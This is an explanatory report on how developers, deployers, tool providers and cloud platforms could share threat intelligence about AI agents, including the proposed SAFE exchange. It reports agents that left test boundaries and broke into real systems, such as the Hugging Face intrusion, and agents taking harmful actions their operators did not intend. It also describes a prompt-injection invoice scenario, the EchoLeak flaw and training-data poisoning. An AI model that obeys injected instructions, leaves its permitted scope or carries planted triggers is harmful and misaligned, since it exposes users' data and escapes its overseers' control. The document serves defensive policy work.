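# Sharing Threat Intelligence About AI Agents Among Developers, Deployers, Tool Providers and Cloud Platforms

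## What each party can see when an AI agent is attacked or misused

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and acts by calling software tools, for example to read a mailbox, query a database, run code or send a payment. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus software that equips the model with tools. One company rarely owns the whole system. A bank may run an agent built by a software firm on a model trained by an AI laboratory, with tools from a dozen suppliers and servers rented from a cloud company. When someone attacks the agent, or uses an agent to attack others, each of these organisations holds only part of the evidence.

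Threat intelligence sharing means passing evidence about attacks to others who can use it to defend themselves. Banks and hospitals already do this for ordinary computer intrusions. The competing proposals for AI agents are a confidential exchange run by industry, a government clearinghouse or a legal duty to report, and protection that cloud companies and tool catalogues build into their own services. All of them depend on what each party has in its logs.

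### Following one request

A clerk at a shipping company might ask the company's agent to check a supplier's new invoice against the contract. The shipping company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent on its own data and systems. The clerk's request goes first to the harness, the software that passes instructions to the model, runs its tool calls and records them. The agent developer, who wrote the harness, may be the shipping company's own engineers, an outside vendor, or the laboratory that trained the model. The harness adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and a list of available tools to the request, then sends everything to the model.

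If the shipping company rents the model directly from its developer, the developer's records begin with the company's calls to the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to trace a harmful agent back to the account behind it. It assumes that the company hosting the model logs the input, output, time, session identifier and customer account for every call. These records are detailed, since the input includes the text of any document the harness has passed along. But the model developer can't see the tools, the machine they run on, or what the agent does in the outside world. For example, it can see that the model requested a payment, but it learns whether the money moved only if the harness reports the result in a later call.

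The model answers the clerk's request with a tool call to fetch the invoice. Many harnesses make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, whose main software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month by July 2026. In MCP's terms, the application the clerk uses is the host, each tool sits behind a server, and the host runs a separate client for each server. MCP's design documents specify that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and passes each server only the context it needs.

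This privacy rule is sensible, but it leaves the tool provider little to judge a request by. In the version that Model Context Protocol (2026) released on July 28, each call carries the tool's name, the arguments, and the client software's name and version. The invoice provider can therefore log which program requested which invoice, along with any login the server requires, but not what the clerk wanted or which other tools the agent had just used. The same release dropped the protocol's session identifier, which clients previously had to attach to every request after the first, so a provider that wants to group one agent's calls must now issue its own identifier.

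The tool usually runs on a cloud platform, which provides the computing, storage, identity and model-hosting services that agents run on. When the agent opens a file there, the platform can record which identity opened it and when, but the entry does not include the reason.

Now suppose an attacker has hidden a line in the invoice telling the agent to mail the customer list to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads are meant to redirect its actions. If the attack works, the invoice provider's logs show an ordinary download, and the cloud platform's logs show an authorised file read. The model developer's records contain the hidden line, followed by a request to open the customer list, but the line is inside one input among millions. The harness has the most complete record, including the outgoing mail, but the shipping company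 may have no reason to look at it and doesn't know whether other firms received the same invoice. The customers on the list don't know about the attack until somebody misuses their data.

Another party is the tool registry, a catalogue or marketplace from which agents or their users install tools. Somebody at the shipping company installed the invoice tool before any of this happened, perhaps from a registry. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official catalogue, which is still in preview. The catalogue stores a tool server's name, where to find its code and how to start it. Package sites such as npm hold the code itself. The registry checks that a publisher controls the account or web domain in the server's name, but leaves code scanning to the package sites and to marketplaces that copy its listings, perhaps once an hour. Agents are supposed to consult those marketplaces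 instead of the registry. The registry's maintainers therefore know who published a tool and can take it down, but they may well not know who is running it.

| Party | What it typically records | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (customer uses its service directly) | Input, output, time, session and account for each model call | The tools, the machine they run on, effects in the outside world |
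| Agent developer | Harness code, system prompts, version history; logs of individual runs only if it hosts the agent or the deployer sends them | The deployer's data and daily use, where the deployer runs the agent itself |
| Deployer | Users' requests, harness logs, tool calls and results, its own systems' logs | The model's training and inner safeguards; other organisations under the same attack |
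| Tool provider | Tool name, arguments, client software, login, the result it returned | The conversation, the user's aim, calls to other tools |
| Tool registry | Publisher, version, location of the code | Tool calls; often, which organisations run the tool |
| Cloud platform | Identities, access to files and services, network traffic, billing; model inputs and outputs if it hosts the model and its terms allow | The purpose of an authorised action; activity on other clouds |
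| Outside victim | Incoming traffic, the accounts used, messages, damage | The model, session and customer account behind the agent |

Chocron and colleagues care most about the last row, which they illustrate with the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack on its infrastructure and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in an evaluation of its own agents. No one knew whose agents were behind the attack until the two investigations connected, because the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. OpenAI was both model developer and deployer, so it held more of the evidence than a model developer normally would. If an ordinary customer had launched the attack, the same evidence would have been split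 among three parties.

Chocron and colleagues add that human attackers pose the same difficulty, and that investigators with platform records, payment trails and court orders do solve individual cases. Their concern is that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can generate cases faster than people can work through them.

### What the logs hold, and for how long

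The table describes what each party can record, which may differ from what it keeps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would want: the system and user prompts, outside content such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, the inputs and outputs of every part of the harness, and the times and identifiers that link these together. An agent trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and permissions. Even a full trace can lack relevant information. The paper notes that when an agent works through a browser, its log consists of snapshots, which may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

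Logs are harder to interpret when several agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging all actions, messages between agents and intermediate outputs, and giving each running copy of an agent its own persistent identifier. Without these identifiers, investigators cannot tell apart the log entries of two copies of the same agent.

Some of this logging is becoming mandatory for deployers. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists the relevant rules, including an article of the EU's AI Act that will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control once those duties apply. Each organisation must determine for itself whether a given use is high-risk. The paper also cites a verification standard from OWASP, a software-security foundation, under which organisations should log AI interactions with their session context.

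Model developers delete inputs and outputs on a schedule. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. There are good privacy reasons for these practices, but a victim who needs six weeks to work out what happened may find that the only record linking the attack to an account no longer exists.

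### How the type of deployment changes the picture

In a January 2026 notice, NIST asked how threats to agents vary with deployment method and hosting, which suggests that the US government did not consider the question settled. The most useful account so far of what each party can see is *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether outsiders could detect AI systems that escape human control. It draws on published literature and 14 anonymous expert interviews, only four of which informed the part on infrastructure, and it describes its frameworks as exploratory. Although the paper is about runaway agents, the same parties hold the logs when an attacker causes the trouble.

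In a cloud-hosted deployment, an organisation runs its own agent in a cloud environment it governs and reaches the model through a commercial service. The model host logs each reasoning step, and the organisation's own monitoring logs each tool call. Deployers can see the most in this arrangement, if they have switched on their logging.

A second type comes embedded in a vendor's product, such as an assistant inside a customer-management system. The client organisation did not build the agent and could set its access only as far as the vendor's set-up screens allow. The vendor holds the logs, and the client receives a filtered view of its own activity. Bollinger and colleagues treat the vendor as the deployer and the client as something like a tool provider. The same agent may serve hundreds of clients, and if an attacker works through them one after another, only the vendor can see the pattern.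 Bollinger and colleagues found no obligation on the vendor to disclose it. A single report from the vendor could cover hundreds of victims, all of whom might otherwise remain unaware of the attack.

Self-hosting can be hybrid or fully local. In a hybrid deployment, the harness, files and tool calls stay on the organisation's own machines while the model runs elsewhere. With Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for example, screenshots, keystrokes and files stay with the customer, and the model calls go to Anthropic. In a fully local deployment, the model also runs on the operator's hardware, and no outside company sees anything. This privacy is useful to a hospital guarding patient records, but also to an attacker. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 modified open-weight models (models whose files anyone may download and alter), which complied with 80% of unsafe prompts,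 against 19.2% for the unmodified versions. Model developers would not catch an agent built on one of these modified models by exchanging logs, because the traces it leaves are with its victims.

Many deployers reach a laboratory's model through a cloud platform, an arrangement between a fully local agent and the laboratory's own service that the word "vendor" tends to obscure. On Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models, AWS copies each model into accounts that the model developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs, according to AWS's documentation. In this case, the cloud platform has the visibility that the table above attributes to the model developer. A victim who suspects that a Claude model on Bedrock drove an attack needs AWS's records, which Anthropic cannot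 provide.

How much traffic AWS retains depends on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that for most OpenAI models, AWS retains, for up to 30 days, the traffic that an automated classifier flags. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it retains all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review the flagged part. Certain large customers are exempt until December 31, 2026. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS retains nothing for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Customers can also set their accounts to zero retention, but Bedrock will not then run models that require retention.

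These terms can change within months. In June 2026 AWS required customers who wanted certain models to accept a setting that let AWS share their prompts and outputs with the model developer. Later that year AWS relabelled the setting as a legacy option and said it shares no such content with model developers. Anyone who had designed an exchange around what the model developer can see would have had to redesign it.

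A cloud platform does not see what happens on its competitors' systems either. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer logging for agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) finds that they have converged on common conventions for it. Yet each service mainly observes models running on its own systems, and none signs the record of an individual model call in a way that would let a third party check that it has not been altered. *NovaFabric* presents a logging system meant to fill these gaps, so its assessment of them is not independent.

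### Terms and channels for sharing

NIST (2017) defines threat information as anything related to a threat that might help an organisation protect itself or detect what an attacker is doing. Threat intelligence is evidence about attacks or attackers that has been processed so that others can act on it. For example, a raw log of the shipping company's incident is threat information, while a note listing what other firms should look for is threat intelligence.

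Such a note can contain indicators, techniques or both. An indicator is a specific trace to search for, such as the address that received the customer list or the digital fingerprint of a tampered tool. A technique is a way of carrying out an attack, such as planting instructions in invoices that an accounts agent will open. Indicators can go out of date quickly, since an attacker can change an address in minutes. Techniques stay useful for longer, but defenders have to do more work to turn them into something a computer can detect.

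EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make it give up private data without any action by the user. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711, a CVE being the identifier given to a publicly known software vulnerability (a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has). Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories leave out the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the design of the filters. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or distinguished them and complied anyway. The two failures probably call for different repairs in other companies' agents.

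Ezell and colleagues adopt the definition of an incident from the OECD (an intergovernmental economic body), which requires actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is narrower than a hazard, covering only events that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent following an injected instruction until a mail filter stopped the message. An unexploited vulnerability in a product is a hazard but not a near miss, because no such event has happened yet. A reporting rule that covers only incidents would leave out the mail-filter case, even though other deployers could learn just as much from it.

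Organisations already have channels for sharing threat intelligence, such as information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which are membership bodies that circulate it within a sector. Finance and health care each have an ISAC. The reasoning, according to Packt's *Threat intelligence sharing*, is that attackers who target an industry have a harder time once all its members know their methods.

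Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender of a report attaches one of five labels to set who may see it. RED restricts the report to the individual recipients. AMBER+STRICT lets them share it with people in their own organisation who need it, and plain AMBER extends this to the organisation's clients. GREEN permits circulation within the wider professional community but not in public, and CLEAR sets no limit. The difference between the two AMBER labels matters a lot to a cloud platform or tool provider, because it determines whether the company may warn its customers. The protocol relies on trust, since no software stops a recipient from forwarding a RED report.

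STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for encoding threat reports so that software can read them. It defines standard objects for indicators, attack patterns, malware and attackers, and relationships that link them, so a report on the invoice attack could link the outside address to a description of the technique. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the protocol for sending those objects. A server offers collections of them over the web, and members' systems fetch whatever is new. Both standards predate the wide use of AI agents, and how well they can represent a failure inside an agent is open to dispute.

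### What joining two views can buy

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so they are hard to find even with an excellent detector. In a hypothetical example, a model developer examines 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. On average, it produces 9.9 true alerts (10 × 0.99) and about 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001), so an analyst who opens an alert has about a 1% chance of finding an attack. Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly help, because the innocent sessions would still produce about 1,000 false alerts.

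Suppose a cloud platform runs a second detector with the same error rates on the same sessions, using its own records of files opened and addresses contacted. If the two companies investigate only the sessions that both detectors flag, about 9.8 true alerts remain (10 × 0.99 × 0.99), along with about 1 false one (999,990 × 0.001 × 0.001). About nine in ten alerts are now real, but the share of attacks missed rises from 1% to about 2%.

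Odds make the same result easier to generalise. Before any alert, the odds that a session is malicious are 10 to 999,990, or roughly 1 to 100,000. An alert multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.99 / 0.001 = 990, which gives about 1 to 101. A second, independent alert multiplies them by 990 again, to about 9.8 to 1.

The figures are optimistic. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed a security engineer who had spent years trying to flag anomalous server and browser behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures of known attacks had worked better. If the same is true for agents, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate is most likely to come from someone who has already seen the attack, which is a reason to share threat intelligence.

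The calculation also assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, so that when one wrongly flags an innocent session or misses a malicious one, the other is no more likely to make the same mistake. This assumption will often be wrong. For example, when a company tests its own defences, its staff send hostile-looking prompts and open unusual files, which will set off both detectors. If one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also sets off the second, 100 false alerts remain beside the 9.8 true ones, and fewer than one alert in ten is real. Detectors that work from different kinds of records should share fewer errors than two that read the same text, but how many they share can only be known by measuring.

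Finally, the two companies need a join key, an identifier that shows when their records concern the same event, to match sessions. If they can match only half of the sessions, a rule that requires agreement will find about 5 of the 10 attacks. Model Context Protocol (2026) standardises the names of trace identifiers that can follow a call from the host application to the tool server and on to whatever the server calls next. These identifiers help the parties along that path if each party passes them on and keeps them. Hugging Face was not on any such path. It had traffic from an unknown agent, and OpenAI had sessions that did not name the victim.

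## The case for a confidential exchange run by industry

If the shipping company investigated the invoice attack, other firms that received the same invoice would learn nothing from its findings. Supporters of an industry exchange want the company to be able to report the attack in confidence, so that analysts can compare its account with others and warn everybody else. The most detailed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published as a draft on August 4, 2026. The alliance is a coalition of technology companies that the chip maker Nvidia launched eight days earlier. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, now runs it.

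The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) points out that companies often investigate AI security incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves. When someone reports an ordinary software flaw, the vendor repairs it, and other companies use its CVE identifier to find out what to fix. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks this process doesn't suit agents. He told Muncaster (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026) that when a model uses access it should not have reached, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". This is slightly overstated, since EchoLeak, a flaw in a Microsoft product, received both. But Microsoft's repair doesn't show other companies whether their own agents would obey the same kind of hidden instruction.

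Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. A breach tends to become public eventually because it has victims. When an agent probes a boundary and fails, there is no victim, so the company that notices has no reason to tell anyone, and companies running similar agents don't learn that theirs might do the same.

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies share less once they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or helping a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes this argument in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The brief adds that voluntary channels suit near misses better than legal duties do, because a duty broad enough to catch every warning sign would produce so many reports that the serious ones would be hard to find.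 The Forum's members would have to comply with any such duty, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But the problem of volume is real, because the arithmetic on false alarms in the previous section applies as much to an agency reading reports as to an analyst reading alerts.

An industry exchange can also move quickly and cross borders. The alliance published a draft within days of its launch, faster than a legislature could. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security* lists Samsung, Siemens, SAP and Thales among the alliance's first partners, alongside American firms. A national reporting duty, by contrast, covers only companies under one government's jurisdiction.

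### What members would agree to do

People from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft calls for AI developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Together, these groups hold nearly all the records described in the previous section. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". Joining would be voluntary, but members would take on specific duties.

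Members would report an incident when an AI system does any of the following:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

The theft of the customer list would count under the second heading. If the mail filter had stopped the message, the company might owe no report, because members would report only certain near misses. Given Krell's argument, it matters a great deal which near misses the final text includes, and there is no agreed definition to borrow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts every near miss as an incident, but only as a working definition, and does not claim that an organisation could apply it as it stands.

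An awkward side effect of the third heading is that operators who watch their agents closely will form suspicions early and owe a report, while careless ones may never suspect anything. The other two headings do not mention suspicion, but a company can still report only what it notices.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". In the incidents that led to SAFE, agents undergoing security tests left the test boundaries and reached real companies' systems. An agent in that position may treat a real server as part of the exercise, and its operator may have believed the exercise was sealed off. Such a belief may explain the incident but does not remove the duty to report it.

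Whatever the agent intended, the damage is the same and the owner of the server needs to know what happened. A test of intent would also leave the decision to the company with the most to lose from a report. That company would have to establish how its model had understood the situation, perhaps from written reasoning that the company no longer has or that does not reflect how the model reached its decision. It is much easier to establish whether the agent entered the system.

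After an incident, members would preserve the prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials involved. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a commentary from a technology company, counts nine categories of evidence, including the moments when a human approved an action. It argues that the list will determine which events the exchange can examine, because the exchange will in effect miss any event that left none of these records. Members would have to revoke the credentials before storing the rest of the evidence, since an archive of working passwords would attract attackers.

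Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told Axios that the harness is the agent's "flight recorder". This fits the previous section's finding that the harness usually has the fullest record, and it suggests that SAFE most needs the organisations that hold those records. When an agent is embedded in a vendor's product, SAFE needs the vendor, because the client has only a filtered view. Keeping such records on a large scale seems feasible. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a system at Uber that reconstructs agent activity from prompt to outcome for more than 200,000 sessions a day.

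The draft sets a separate deadline for each kind of disclosure. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report these terms:

| When | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| Within 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Within four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
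| Within 90 days | Provide an update on remediation |

Spacing the reports out avoids a problem that the Frontier Model Forum finds in many reporting rules, which set deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause. A member has four business days to describe what it knows so far, and much longer to explain the repair. Security, legal and investigative constraints can all delay publication past the 30-day deadline, and a member that didn't want to publish could probably cite one of them.

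Even so, 30 days would be a large improvement on current practice. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has compiled a ledger of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. The comparison with SAFE is loose, because Manifold counts from the agent's first action, which may be weeks before anyone notices. The ledger also leaves out undisclosed incidents, so it cannot show how much companies keep to themselves.

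SAFE would look for recurring failures in the reports it received and recommend controls against them. The Linux Foundation expects it to publish tests, detection rules, reference configurations, guidance on responding to incidents, and policies that software can apply directly. For the invoice attack, a test might plant a harmless instruction in a sample invoice and check whether an accounts agent follows it. A policy might stop the agent from mailing customer records to an address it has never used. Other companies could use both without learning the shipping company's name. Some of the tooling already exists, such as Microsoft's open-source RAMPART, which turns real incidents into tests that run again each time the software changes.

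In early September 2026, the front page of the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. The case for SAFE therefore rests on its design and on the record of similar schemes.

### The aviation model

The alliance modeled its exchange on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for American aviation. A pilot who has made a mistake sends a report to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the identifying details before anybody else sees the report. It returns the paper strip bearing the pilot's identity as proof of filing and keeps no copy. If the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or repeat offenders. According to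 TinyFish, the system has received more than a million reports without exposing anyone's identity.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN development official, describes filing one such report. He thought air traffic control had cleared him to enter the controlled airspace around a busy airport, but another radio call had drowned out part of the instruction, which was to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same overlap of calls could kill people on another day. He reported it because NASA had no stake in blaming him and because filing gave him limited immunity.

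SAFE lacks most of what persuaded him. The draft lists removing identities as a principle, but SAFE does not yet have a system for doing it. Identities would also be harder to hide than in NASA's system, because a report about a pilot in the wrong airspace could come from any of thousands of people, while a report about an advanced model that broke out of a security test could come from only a handful of companies. A competitor might guess which one from the technical details alone. SAFE's deadlines limit confidentiality further, since members must notify the affected organisations and normally publish a factual account within a month.

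SAFE also doesn't offer legal protection to those who report. Better drafting couldn't fix this, because an industry body can't waive a regulator's fine or stop a customer from suing. ASRS can offer protection only because the regulator agreed to honour it, so any equivalent for SAFE would have to come from a government.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader of the CircleID essay, points out another difference between aviation and AI. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, so a pilot who keeps quiet risks a penalty that a prompt report would have avoided. An AI company's mistake is often visible only in its own logs, and Flores asks what leverage SAFE would have over a company that said nothing. Accascina replied that a common system of record is better than none. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the question, and a near miss is the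 kind of event for which only the company has evidence.

The supporters' analogy also mixes two aviation systems. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a way to analyse and respond to flight accidents, and Boitano connects it with flight recorders. But ASRS's protection doesn't cover accidents, and it works mainly from people's written accounts. Flight recorders are used in accident investigations, where officials have legal powers to collect evidence. SAFE would ask companies for both frank reports and recorder-quality evidence, without the immunity ASRS offers or the legal powers investigators have. Combining the two could teach more than either alone, because a trace can show that an honest account is mistaken, but it also asks much more of a company that is worried about being sued.

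Accascina's main concern is who will run the exchange. The draft recommends that no single vendor or industry segment should control SAFE's findings. He accepts this aim but objects that participating organisations would still run the exchange, with governments only observing and no international public body involved. Whoever runs it will decide what counts as an incident and which lessons emerge, and he regards these as public functions. His precedent is ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet names and addresses. It grew out of a 1998 US government paper, and he says its international legitimacy did not match its role until 2016. He wants industry to keep building SAFE, with public-interest institutions involved from the start.

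His rule is to keep reports confidential and publish the lessons from them, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. ASRS already works this way, since anyone can read its database and bulletins. Public lessons can also reach firms that would never join an alliance of technology companies, including many of those that received the poisoned invoice.

### Exchanges that already run

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted it. It covers vulnerabilities (such as ways to get past a model's safeguards), threats (such as actors trying to gain access to models or manipulate them), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving detection,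 testing models or planning for incidents. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that the agreement works because its scope is narrow. It brings together teams building defences against the same few risks, and they receive only what they can use. A vague mandate can flood members with reports of little value while the people who most need a warning never get one. The SAFE draft is open to this criticism because its members would range from chip makers to hospitals and its reviews would cover everything from the model to human operations. SAFE would probably have to divide its members into smaller groups so that tool providers did not have to read reports about model training.

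The Forum says that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gives no figures and describes no individual case, so outsiders have to take this on trust. The agreement does show that direct competitors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, will sign terms for exchanging sensitive information when the terms are narrow enough.

A small group of developers can also protect people outside the group. If one developer learned of the hidden line in the invoice and told the others, they could train their models to resist that kind of instruction, and every deployer of those models would benefit without joining the group. But the shipping company is not part of the agreement, so it could not report the attack there, and no warning would reach the other recipients of the invoice. Hugging Face was not among the six companies either when OpenAI's agents broke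 into it in July 2026.

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, add little to this. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to share information with government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It said it might also consider informing other outside organisations. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard. Both provisions depended on a model's capabilities, so an attack on a customer's agent would not have triggered either, however many other customers were exposed to it.

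The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat intelligence, requires its members to contribute. Jeremy Brown of Trinity Cyber, a member company, writes in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (2026) that his company supplies several thousand indicators a week and receives other members' indicators in return. Members can also show one another research before they publish it, under a programme called Early Share. Brown says that indicators supply leads, and that their real value comes when another team connects one to its own observations. His article, published on the alliance's own website, does not measure how many attacks the exchange has stopped.

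A contribution rule discourages members from taking intelligence without giving any, but SAFE could not simply copy it. Security companies find new indicators every day and can count them. Serious agent incidents are much rarer, and a well-run company might go a year without one. If SAFE demanded a fixed number of reports, members would fill the quota with trivial near misses. SAFE could instead require every member to run its published tests and report the results. A member with no incidents could meet that requirement, and the results would show which agents still fail.

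### The missing developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance when the draft appeared, as Cybersecurity Dive noted, even though incidents involving their models had prompted the proposal. Two months later, on October 9, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that neither company was on the alliance's list, and that Google and Meta were also absent. When asked why OpenAI had not joined, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that the Linux Foundation was still vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of companies, but he did not say that OpenAI was among them.

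Part of the explanation may be that the alliance, besides planning an exchange, campaigns for open-weight models and wants regulators to treat them as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A company that mostly sells closed models might hesitate to send its worst failures to a body that promotes open ones. The draft would apply the same rules to both, but SAFE's neutrality would be more convincing if it were separate from the alliance. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Meta signed an industry letter in support of open-weight models that same July, and Anthropic did not. The three companies' signatures suggest that the campaign can't be the whole reason.

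Weatherford also said that Nvidia was trying to "get in front of" a debate in Washington about new AI laws. Critics could take this to mean that SAFE is partly an attempt to head off regulation. If it is, the design might still be good, but its supporters would have a reason to announce the exchange even if it never worked.

How much the absences matter depends on where an agent runs. Amazon joined the alliance on the day the draft appeared, and Microsoft is also a member. Anthropic's absence matters little when a deployer reaches a Claude model through Bedrock, because Amazon holds any records that exist. Deployers and agent developers can also contribute their harness logs, whichever model they use. The absences matter much more when a company calls OpenAI's or Anthropic's own service, or when one of these laboratories runs the agent itself. The Hugging Face case was an example, since OpenAI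 held the sessions.

Amazon and Microsoft are also in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot, so they might be able to pass warnings between the two groups, depending on what the Forum's agreement allows them to share. It would be simpler for the two bodies to agree on a common format and a rule for referring incidents to each other. The Forum says it wants its sharing to work alongside other initiatives.

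The alliance's size is weaker evidence of support for SAFE than it seems. Nvidia counted more than 120 member organisations in August, and more have joined since. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But joining the alliance does not commit a company to SAFE's duties, which are still a draft. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), for example, announces that the software company has joined to share practical work on securing agents and learn from others. Sharing such work is useful, but it is much easier than telling competitors within four business days that the company's own agent has broken into somebody else's system.

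## The case for a government clearinghouse or a legal duty to report

A company that would never describe an embarrassing failure to its competitors might describe it to a government agency. Some people want the government to collect the information companies volunteer and warn everyone else. Others think companies will hide embarrassing failures unless the law requires disclosure. It is possible to support one proposal and reject the other, because a clearinghouse can rely entirely on voluntary reports, and a regulator can require reports without sharing them.

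### Collecting what companies volunteer

Government can offer things an industry exchange cannot, such as the kind of waiver that protects pilots who report their mistakes. Government agencies also know things about attackers that companies don't, such as which industries foreign intelligence services are trying to infiltrate. They already deal with small hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are unlikely to join an alliance of technology companies.

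The US government had a voluntary channel for reporting AI incidents before any of the current proposals appeared. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks, published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The playbook grew out of two 2024 exercises in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to an attack on an AI system. Companies that build or use AI follow a checklist to send CISA details of incidents and vulnerabilities, and CISA passes on what could help its partners. The shipping company could have used this channel to report the poisoned invoice, since it covers incidents as well as software flaws.

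A channel like this depends on the agency behind it, and CISA has since weakened. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the Trump administration hollowed out the agency, ended an important mechanism for working with industry and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. In February 2026, CISA was still hiring to replace lost staff.

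The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for a more permanent body, an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, would set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC to serve a technology rather than a sector.

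It is unclear who should belong to the AI-ISAC. Under the Action Plan, it would promote sharing "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". On a narrow reading, its members would be banks, hospitals and power companies, which mostly deploy agents built by others. But Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a centre for the AI industry, where AI companies would probably exchange threat information and brief the government.

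Banerjee and Aarne go further in *AI Integrity* (2026). They want the centre to link the developers of the most advanced models with national security agencies. They worry about attackers who plant text in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when it encounters a trigger. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this to models of very different sizes. A hospital using such a model would be unlikely to notice. But a developer that found the documents could tell other developers what to search for, and an intelligence agency might know who had planted them.

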